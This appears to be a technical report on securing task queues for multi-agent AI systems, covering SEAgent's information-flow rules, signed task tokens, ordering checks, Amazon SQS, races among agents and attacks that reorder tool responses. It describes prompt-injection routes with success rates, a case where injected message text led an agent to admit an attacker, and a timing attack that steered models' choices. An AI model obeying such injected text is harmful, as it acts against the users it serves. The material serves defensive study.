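SEAgent keeps a graph of each round of work, in which the nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and the arrows show how information flows between them. Labels record details such as whether a source is trusted and how sensitive a tool is. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive tool from changing data or running programs if untrusted outside material came earlier on the path. Another stops an agent from emailing sensitive personal data it has just read.

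The framework addresses five routes of attack, which Ji and colleagues tested to very different degrees:

| Route | Evidence that SEAgent stops it |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection by a malicious user | An argument from the design, which keeps users' histories apart |
| Indirect prompt injection through a tool's results | No successful attacks on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo |
| Malicious text in a database that the agent searches | No successful attacks on an extended version of InjecAgent |
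| Messages that make a trusted agent misuse its authority | One worked case |
| Untrusted agents from third parties | The same case |

Without protection, 39.14% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. In the InjecAgent tests, malicious database text succeeded 49.67% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of harm. The reduction to zero is a strong result for these two routes, given correct labels. In the worked case, a web-browsing agent from an unverified source asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The browsing agent had no access to the lock, but the lock agent did. SEAgent traced the path from the unverified agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocked the call.

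SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids. This makes it easier to install, but an operator who forgets a rule or mislabels a tool leaves a gap and gets no warning. A user who gets a prompt can also choose to allow the same pattern permanently.

### The cost to useful work

Ji and colleagues measured useful work on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools. In the version of the test that used SEAgent's memory component, the average share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. They describe this as a modest difference, but the average hides a large drop:

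| Tools needed | Correct without protection | Correct with SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| Two | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| Three or more | 66.67% | 77.78% |

The two-tool tasks also took 5.62 seconds on average instead of 1.83. Ji and colleagues attribute the extra time to the short conversations in this test, which make the memory component's fixed overhead more noticeable. They don't explain the fall in correctness. In the version of the test without the memory component, the score for two-tool tasks fell by about eight points, and SEAgent wrongly blocked none of them. The rules themselves may therefore have caused little of the fall in correctness.

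SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in that version, both involving three or more tools. In each, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would unblock the tasks. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant an instruction there without triggering the rule.

Alice's project has the same problem. Her agent reads bug reports from strangers and then writes code. If the operator labels the reports as untrusted and the writing tool as moderately sensitive, the first rule forbids the job she wants done. The operator could have SEAgent prompt Alice for approval instead of blocking the call, or allow writing only to a draft branch.

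The multi-agent tests can't measure how often this would happen, because the researchers used simulated tools for the travel and mortgage application tasks and so left the security rules switched off. Agents reached 74.24% of their goals in the travel tasks with SEAgent and 71.97% without it. In the mortgage tasks, they reached 63.11% with it and 52.46% without it. These gains can't have come from access control, and Ji and colleagues credit the memory component only with reducing the amount of text used.

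### A valid signature on a bad task

The main objection to signed tokens is that a signature proves only who issued a task, and an attacker may be able to make a trusted agent issue a bad one. Safin and colleagues demonstrated the extreme case, in which the attacker holds the key. Ji and colleagues found a subtler case while testing CaMeL, an earlier defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text.

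A homeowner asked an agent to let her daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. The agent correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the message also contained an attacker's text with a different ID, and the agent gave access to the attacker. If the issuer had signed a task token after the agent read the message, the token would not have helped, because its digest would have covered the attacker's ID. The intersection rule would also have allowed the action, since the homeowner may admit guests and had asked the agent to admit one.

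Google has also concluded that a valid access token is no longer enough for agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, the company said in November 2026 that its older interfaces were built for apps in which a valid token "implied user intent". From February 2027, agents must connect to Google Workspace through a special command-line program or through servers that check permissions and ask a person to confirm sensitive actions.

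The objection is correct about what a signature proves, but it is a reason to add checks, not to drop tokens. Without tokens, Bob can edit the queue directly instead of having to deceive whoever decides what to sign. That decision is safer with a separate issuer than with the agents, because a manipulated agent can then request a bad token but can't create one, and the issuer can refuse anything outside the effective permissions.

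For the few actions that could do serious damage, the issuer can also ask a person for approval and should show them the actual arguments. The homeowner might have noticed an unfamiliar ID. The digest is then more useful, because it prevents anyone from changing the arguments after she approves them. An attacker could do this in Google's ADK when a forged approval didn't have to match the original call.

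People can't check everything, though. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of the US standards agency NIST warns of "consent exhaustion" when people face too many requests. A harmful action can still get through if it looks ordinary, falls within everyone's permissions and doesn't seem important enough to confirm.

### What Agent2Agent and OWASP require

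Version 1.0 of A2A, which its developers froze in March 2026, has strict rules about access to tasks but leaves most of the contents of a task token undefined:

| Question | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Must a server authenticate every request? | Yes |
| Must it check the caller's access to the particular task? | Yes, under rules the developer chooses |
| Must an agent sign its Agent Card? | No, this is optional |
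| Must a request name the action it asks for? | No, the receiving agent infers it from the message |
| Must a credential be tied to one task? | No, the protocol defines no such credential |

The first rule was already in Google's documentation for version 0.2.1 in May 2025. The second would have covered the faults in AgenticMail and Suna, because it requires a server to check access before it returns, cancels or lists tasks, and before any database query that could reveal whether a task exists.

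Since developers choose their own rules, one could perhaps claim compliance for a server that accepts any caller who knows a task's ID. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, advises that an ID alone should not grant access. It also recommends giving the same reply when a task doesn't exist as when the caller isn't allowed to see it, so that an attacker can't discover valid IDs by guessing.

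A2A also lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization. If the client is another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification recommends sending any resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because agents along the chain might otherwise read it.

The protocol doesn't define what such an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. According to AGNTCY, a working draft of the specification adds that the pause itself doesn't authorize anything. An agent also can't assume that an approval covers later messages on the same task, unless the developer, the credential issuer or a protocol extension allows it.

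Software has lagged behind the specification. In June, three months after the specification's developers froze it, WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) announced that version 1.1.0 of the Java toolkit had a new interface for authorizing individual users' access to tasks. Anyone who built on an earlier version may have had to write their own authorization check, and updating won't necessarily add one to their servers.

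The Model Context Protocol is weaker on this point. The security company Mindgard found that a proposal for the protocol's task feature required servers to authenticate and authorize every task request, but that the sentence stating this was missing from the specification published on 28 July 2026.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published its first list for agentic applications in December 2025. The list names risks and, unlike A2A, is not a protocol that software can implement. Two of its ten entries, "Identity and Privilege Abuse" and "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", cover most of the flaws in agent queues. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* summarizes the first as weak limits on permissions and delegation that let agents gain authority through stored credentials, inherited roles or permissions nobody meant to pass on.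 It summarizes the second as a lack of encryption, authentication or checks on what messages mean, which allows tampering and replay.

The intersection rule and a task token address much of both entries, but developers have to work that out themselves because neither A2A nor OWASP's list prescribes a token format. Official requirements may come later. NIST published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received about 650 responses. According to Biometric Update's report on the Authenticate 2026 conference, NIST was first seeking baseline requirements, including how to identify an agent and establish who delegated a task to it.

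## Ordering: sequence numbers, leases and duplicate checks

A signed token proves that nobody has altered a task, but it doesn't show which tasks come before and after it. Suppose Bob has written a change to Alice's software, and her orchestrator queues three signed tasks: review the change, approve it if the review finds no problems, and deploy it to the live site. Bob doesn't have the signing key, but he can rearrange the stored queue. If he moves the deploy task to the front, every signature is still valid, and his change goes live before anyone has reviewed it.

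A delayed message or a crashed worker can have the same effect by accident. Engineers designed most of the following checks for such accidents. The checks work against Bob only if the signature also covers the numbers and links they rely on.

| What goes wrong | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | The deploy task runs before the review | Sequence number |
| Deletion | The approve task disappears | Sequence number |
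| Insertion | Bob adds a file to the change after its approval | Hash chain |
| Replay | The deploy task runs again after Alice has withdrawn the change | One-time key |
| Double claim | Two workers deploy at once | Atomic claim |
| Slow worker | A worker deploys after its lease has expired | Fencing token |

### Sequence numbers

The orchestrator numbers its tasks 1, 2 and 3 and signs each number along with the task. For each submitter, the dispatcher stores the last number it accepted and accepts a new task only if its number is one higher.

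If Bob moves the deploy task to the front, the dispatcher receives number 3 instead of 1 and holds the task back. If he deletes the approve task, the dispatcher accepts 1, then receives 3 and stops. It can't reconstruct the missing task, so it has to request another copy from the orchestrator.

Deleting the last task leaves no gap in the sequence numbers. If Bob removes the deploy task, the dispatcher accepts tasks 1 and 2 and does not detect that a third is missing. The orchestrator can make the deletion detectable by signing the total number of tasks or setting a deadline for the result.

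Each submitter needs its own sequence, because independent programs sharing one would have to coordinate every number. A queue that lets urgent tasks overtake others, as OpenClaw's does within limits, also needs a separate sequence for each workflow or priority. Otherwise, the dispatcher would flag ordinary overtaking as an attack.

### Hash chains

Sequence numbers for each submitter don't catch an insertion by a second submitter. Bob has his own key and sequence, and he is allowed to add files to his own change. He queues a file-adding task between Alice's approve and deploy tasks. Both sequences are in order and all the signatures are valid, but the site gets a file that nobody has reviewed.

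A hash chain ties each task to everything before it:

*h(n)* = *H*(*h(n−1)*, *m(n)*)

Here *m(n)* is the *n*th task, *H* is a hash function and *h(0)* is a starting value that identifies the workflow. The orchestrator signs *h(3)* as part of the deploy task. With Bob's task *x* between *m(2)* and *m(3)*, the dispatcher computes *H*(*H*(*h(2)*, *x*), *m(3)*), which doesn't match *h(3)*, so it refuses to deploy.

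The hashes alone offer no protection, since anyone who can rewrite the whole list can also recompute them. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a chained record of agent sessions in which a server signs the first and last links. Those two signatures are enough for an investigator who reads the record afterwards, but a dispatcher has to decide before the last link exists, so it needs a signature on every link.

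Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, tested a chain of signed messages among agents that have no central orchestrator. Each agent does part of a task and passes the rest on in a message that contains the hash of the previous one. The experiment used teams of four agents and 20 tasks, with five trials of each.

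Without the chain, a malicious agent altered, dropped or invented entries in the list of completed work. This ruined 43% of the runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and 56% with Qwen3.8-27B, counting only runs that reached the malicious agent and had succeeded without an attack. When each agent checked the whole chain, the system caught this tampering every time, but it could narrow the blame only to two neighbouring agents, because a receiver might be falsely accusing the sender.

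A chain also can't stop an agent from signing two versions of the same step. The approving agent could send "approved" to the deploy worker and "rejected" to Alice, and each version would form a valid chain. As Laws and colleagues point out, someone has to compare the two to discover the fraud, and that comparison may happen after the deployment.

### One-time keys

Suppose Alice withdraws the change because it prevents users from logging in. Bob has kept a copy of the signed deploy task and submits it again. A dispatcher that still has its counter rejects the task because its number is 3 and the next number must be 4. Where order doesn't matter, a one-time key gives the same protection, like the one-time number in a task token.

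The key also handles legitimate retries. If the connection fails just after the orchestrator sends the deploy task, the orchestrator can't determine whether the task arrived. It may resend the task under a new sequence number, but if it keeps the same key, the dispatcher detects the duplicate and can return the earlier result.

A request and the permission attached to it need separate records, because an attacker could put an old permission in a new request. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tested replayed requests and replayed permissions 100 times each. The repetitions show whether the software behaves consistently under those two attacks, but not how often it would catch attacks in general.

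Developers can also make repetition less harmful. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends instructions such as "set position to X" over "increase by X", because running the first twice has the same effect as running it once. For the same reason, "deploy version 4.2" is safer than "deploy the next version". This works only if nothing else has changed the state in between. If Alice has gone back to version 4.1, a second "deploy version 4.2" undoes her decision.

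### Atomic claims, leases and fencing tokens

Two workers can take the same task even when there is no attacker. Both see that the deploy task is waiting, then both mark it as theirs. *S-Bus* (2026) defines the general form of this race for agents, in which two agents read the same version of some shared data and both save changes based on it.

An atomic claim checks a task's status and updates it in one operation, changing "waiting" to "claimed" only if the status is still "waiting". If two workers try to claim the same task, only the first succeeds. Anthropic's agent teams use file locks for this purpose.

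If a worker crashes after claiming a task, the claim could block other workers indefinitely, so queues usually grant it as a lease that expires. Suppose worker A claims the deploy task at 14:00 with a ten-minute lease and then stalls. At 14:10 the queue gives the task to worker B, which deploys the change at 14:12. Alice withdraws the change at 14:15. At 14:20 worker A resumes without detecting that its lease has expired, and deploys the change again.

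Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, showed that a program can act on an expired lease even with a perfect lock service. The program can pause at any moment, for instance while it clears unused memory, and its lease can expire before it resumes. Checking the lease just before deploying doesn't solve the problem, because the pause can come between the check and the deployment.

The solution is a fencing token, a number that rises with every new lease. Worker A gets 33 and worker B gets 34. Each sends its number to the deployment server, which records the highest number received and rejects anything lower. If worker A sends 33 after worker B has sent 34, the server rejects it. Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between machines, documents the same sequence of events for its locks. etcd, a data store that many programs use for locking, includes a small demonstration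 of the fault and the fix.

The resource has to check the token, since worker A can't detect that it is late and the queue can't monitor what worker A does. Many outside services, such as email, don't check fencing tokens, so developers may have to route requests through a program that does. A fencing token doesn't guarantee that a task runs only once. If worker A had resumed at 14:11, before the server had received token 34, the server would have accepted both deployments. If the server had recorded a one-time key, it would have rejected the second.

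### Dependencies instead of one fixed order

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined when one event in a distributed system "happened before" another. Event *a* happened before event *b* if one of three conditions holds:

- The same process did both, and did *a* first.
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. The definition doesn't use clock times, which is useful because the clocks of two machines may disagree. If the approving agent received the review's result, the review happened before the approval, even if the review has the later timestamp.

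Many workflows need only some of their tasks in order. Suppose Alice has two unrelated changes, each with its own review, approve and deploy tasks. The six tasks can safely run in any of the 20 orders that keep each change's tasks in sequence. A single numbered sequence would allow only one of those orders. If each task takes ten minutes, that sequence takes an hour, while two workers, each handling one change, would finish in half an hour.

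Happened-before covers everything that could have influenced an event, including things the event doesn't need. The orchestrator submitted the first change before the second, but the second doesn't have to wait for the first. The workflow must therefore state its dependencies. Laws and colleagues describe an extension of their protocol in which each message lists the identities and hashes of the messages it depends on, so that tasks can branch and rejoin. They don't report testing it.

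A dispatcher also has to wait for results. If it starts all three of Alice's tasks in the right order on three workers, the deployment may finish before the review. It should start the deploy task only when the approve task is complete and its result is "approved".

### Checking again at execution

A task may wait for hours, and the facts that justified it can change. Alice might lose her permission to deploy on Tuesday while a task she submitted on Monday is still waiting. The task's signature would still be valid because it records what was true on Monday.

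Under OpenClaw's October 2026 rule, which suits this case, a waiting message could lose permissions but not gain them. In the notation for effective permissions, *R* becomes the set of permissions that Alice had when she submitted the task and also has now. The worker, or preferably the resource it acts on, should compute *R* just before the action.

The files a task acts on can change too. If Bob adds a file through another program, the queue's hash chain doesn't record it. The deploy task should therefore contain a digest of the approved files, which the deployment server checks against the files it is about to install.

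Research on agents has concentrated on outside data that changes between an agent's check and its action. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a test of 66 user tasks in which an agent could check something, such as a file, and act on it after it had changed. They reduced the vulnerabilities in executed runs from 12% to 8% by rewriting the prompt, monitoring the data for changes, and joining the check and the action in one tool.

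A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, placed only two papers in this category. The second found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent plans a click but before it clicks.

### What Amazon SQS guarantees

Amazon Simple Queue Service (SQS) is a hosted queue that developers use for many kinds of software. It has two types, standard and FIFO (first in, first out):

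| | Standard queue | FIFO queue |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Attempted, without a guarantee | Strict within a message group, none between groups |
| Duplicates | Possible | Drops repeats sent within five minutes |
| While a worker has a message | Other messages remain available | The rest of its group waits |

The sender assigns each FIFO message to a group. If Alice's three tasks share a group and the worker takes one at a time, SQS holds back the approve task until the worker deletes the review task or that task's lease runs out, as AWS's *FIFO queue delivery logic in Amazon SQS* explains. But a worker can receive up to ten messages from a group at once, and then has to keep them in order itself.

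SQS preserves the order in which messages arrive, which may not be the order Alice intended. It also treats a deleted task as completed, so a compromised worker could delete the review task without doing it, and SQS would release the approve task.

AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS* says that a FIFO queue doesn't introduce duplicates when a sender retries within five minutes, which is narrower than the "exactly-once processing" AWS advertises. A later retry counts as a new message, according to AWS's *Using the message deduplication ID in Amazon SQS*, so Bob could wait six minutes and replay the deploy task. The deployment server needs its own record of used keys to detect the replay.

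The duplicate check might help an attacker. SQS acknowledges a repeat to its sender but doesn't deliver it. If Bob can send messages to the queue and predict the ID of Alice's next task, he could send a harmless message with that ID first. SQS would then confirm Alice's task but not deliver it. This is an inference from the documented behaviour. Random IDs would make the attack impractical.

The lease in SQS is the visibility timeout, which hides a message from other workers after one worker receives it. It lasts 30 seconds by default, which is short for an agent that may work for many minutes. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, a worker can keep extending it, up to 12 hours after first receiving the message. The same page says SQS can't absolutely guarantee that a message won't be delivered again during the timeout. Even a perfect timeout wouldn't stop worker A's late deployment,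 because SQS doesn't control the deployment server.

### Blocked queues, lost parallelism and stored state

Strict order lets one bad task hold up all those behind it in its group. If the review keeps failing, SQS keeps making it available again while the other tasks wait. A large backlog in one group can also block later messages from other groups, because SQS searches only the first 120,000 messages of a FIFO queue for available groups, according to AWS's *Avoid large message backlogs with the same message group ID*.

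AWS recommends moving a message to a separate "dead-letter" queue after several failures. This unblocks the group, but in Alice's workflow it would remove the failed review and release the approve task, so the approving agent must refuse to continue without a review result.

Groups also limit parallel work. If 20 changes each need three ten-minute tasks, the 60 tasks would take ten hours in a single group. With one group per change and enough workers, they would take half an hour. A sender can also give every message its own group, which removes duplicates but gives up all ordering, as AWS's *Preventing duplicate processing in a multiple-producer/consumer system in Amazon SQS* notes.

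Each check also depends on stored state: the last sequence number, the latest link of the chain, the used keys and the highest fencing token. A dispatcher that loses its counter in a crash and restarts from zero would accept old tasks 1, 2 and 3 as new. The checks themselves take little computing time. Laws and colleagues found that checking a full chain of signatures took negligible time compared with the calls to the language model.

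Strict numbering lets Bob halt Alice's workflow by deleting a single task. A halt is usually better than skipping the approval for a deployment, but it may not be better than skipping one message in a queue of routine notifications.

### Races among agents

Even tasks that start in the right order can interfere with each other if they overlap. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live computing cluster. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software, and another had to create a small trial copy of one of those services.

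The first agent listed the services before the copy existed. The second read the faulty version number before the repair and built its copy from that version. Both reported success, but the cluster still had a faulty copy waiting to receive users. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this. A better model wouldn't have helped, because each agent acted correctly on what it had read.

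The researchers built ten such pairs of tasks and ran each pair ten times per method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Correct in 13% of trials |
| Locks held until the agent finishes | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Discard and restart after a conflict | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83× the tokens |
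| CoAgent | 1.4× | About 5% below one-at-a-time correctness, 1.15× the tokens |

CoAgent fixes an order for the agents in advance. When an agent changes data that a later agent in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which repairs only the affected part of its work. In five of 100 trials, an agent wrongly decided that a notice didn't matter. The researchers designed every pair to conflict, so the 13% figure doesn't show how often agents fail in normal use.

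Khan (2026) shows the effect of such design choices in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, agents acted on stale information in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the workload. Khan designed two of the workloads to produce the lowest and highest rates. Preventing this by checking for conflicts before saving increased token use by about 8% on one workload, while using locks multiplied it by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

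Khan also found such faults in existing software. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, one update could silently overwrite another. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, tool calls could take effect out of order until Khan added a component that released them in sequence.

Locks can also stop work completely. *DPBench* (2026) used a puzzle in which diners around a table each need two forks and share them with their neighbours. If everyone picks up one fork and waits for the other, nobody eats. When five agents acted at once without communicating, they got stuck in 25% of trials with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructing the Gemini agents to pick up the forks in a fixed order reduced this to zero.

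### Deliberate reordering

All these races were accidental, and there is little published evidence on deliberate reordering. The closest experiment reordered the information an agent received rather than its tasks. *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) assumed an attacker who controls a proxy or queue and can only delay genuine tool responses. An agent received three responses and chose one of three suppliers. The attacker delayed a response by 136 milliseconds in one scenario and by 66 milliseconds in the other.

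The table shows how often each model chose the supplier the attacker wanted, over 30 runs in each condition:

| Model | Cloud backup, normal → delayed | Shipping, normal → delayed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 83.3% | 10% → 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% → 6.7% | 100% → 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% → 13.3% | 13.3% → 20% |

Vashagh chose the delays using the OpenAI model, which may partly explain why they worked best on that model. On Gemini they had the opposite of the intended effect. DeepSeek's small changes may be due to chance, since its rate under the normal shipping order was 13.3% in one set of runs and 33.3% in another. The study tested only two invented decisions, so it shows that order can change an agent's choice but not how often an attacker could exploit this.

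The most practical defence in the study was a barrier, which holds the tools' responses until all have arrived and then presents them in a fixed order. With the barrier, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude never chose the attacker's supplier. But the agent has to wait for its slowest tool, and unless the developer sets a time limit, an attacker who can delay a response indefinitely could stop the agent from deciding.
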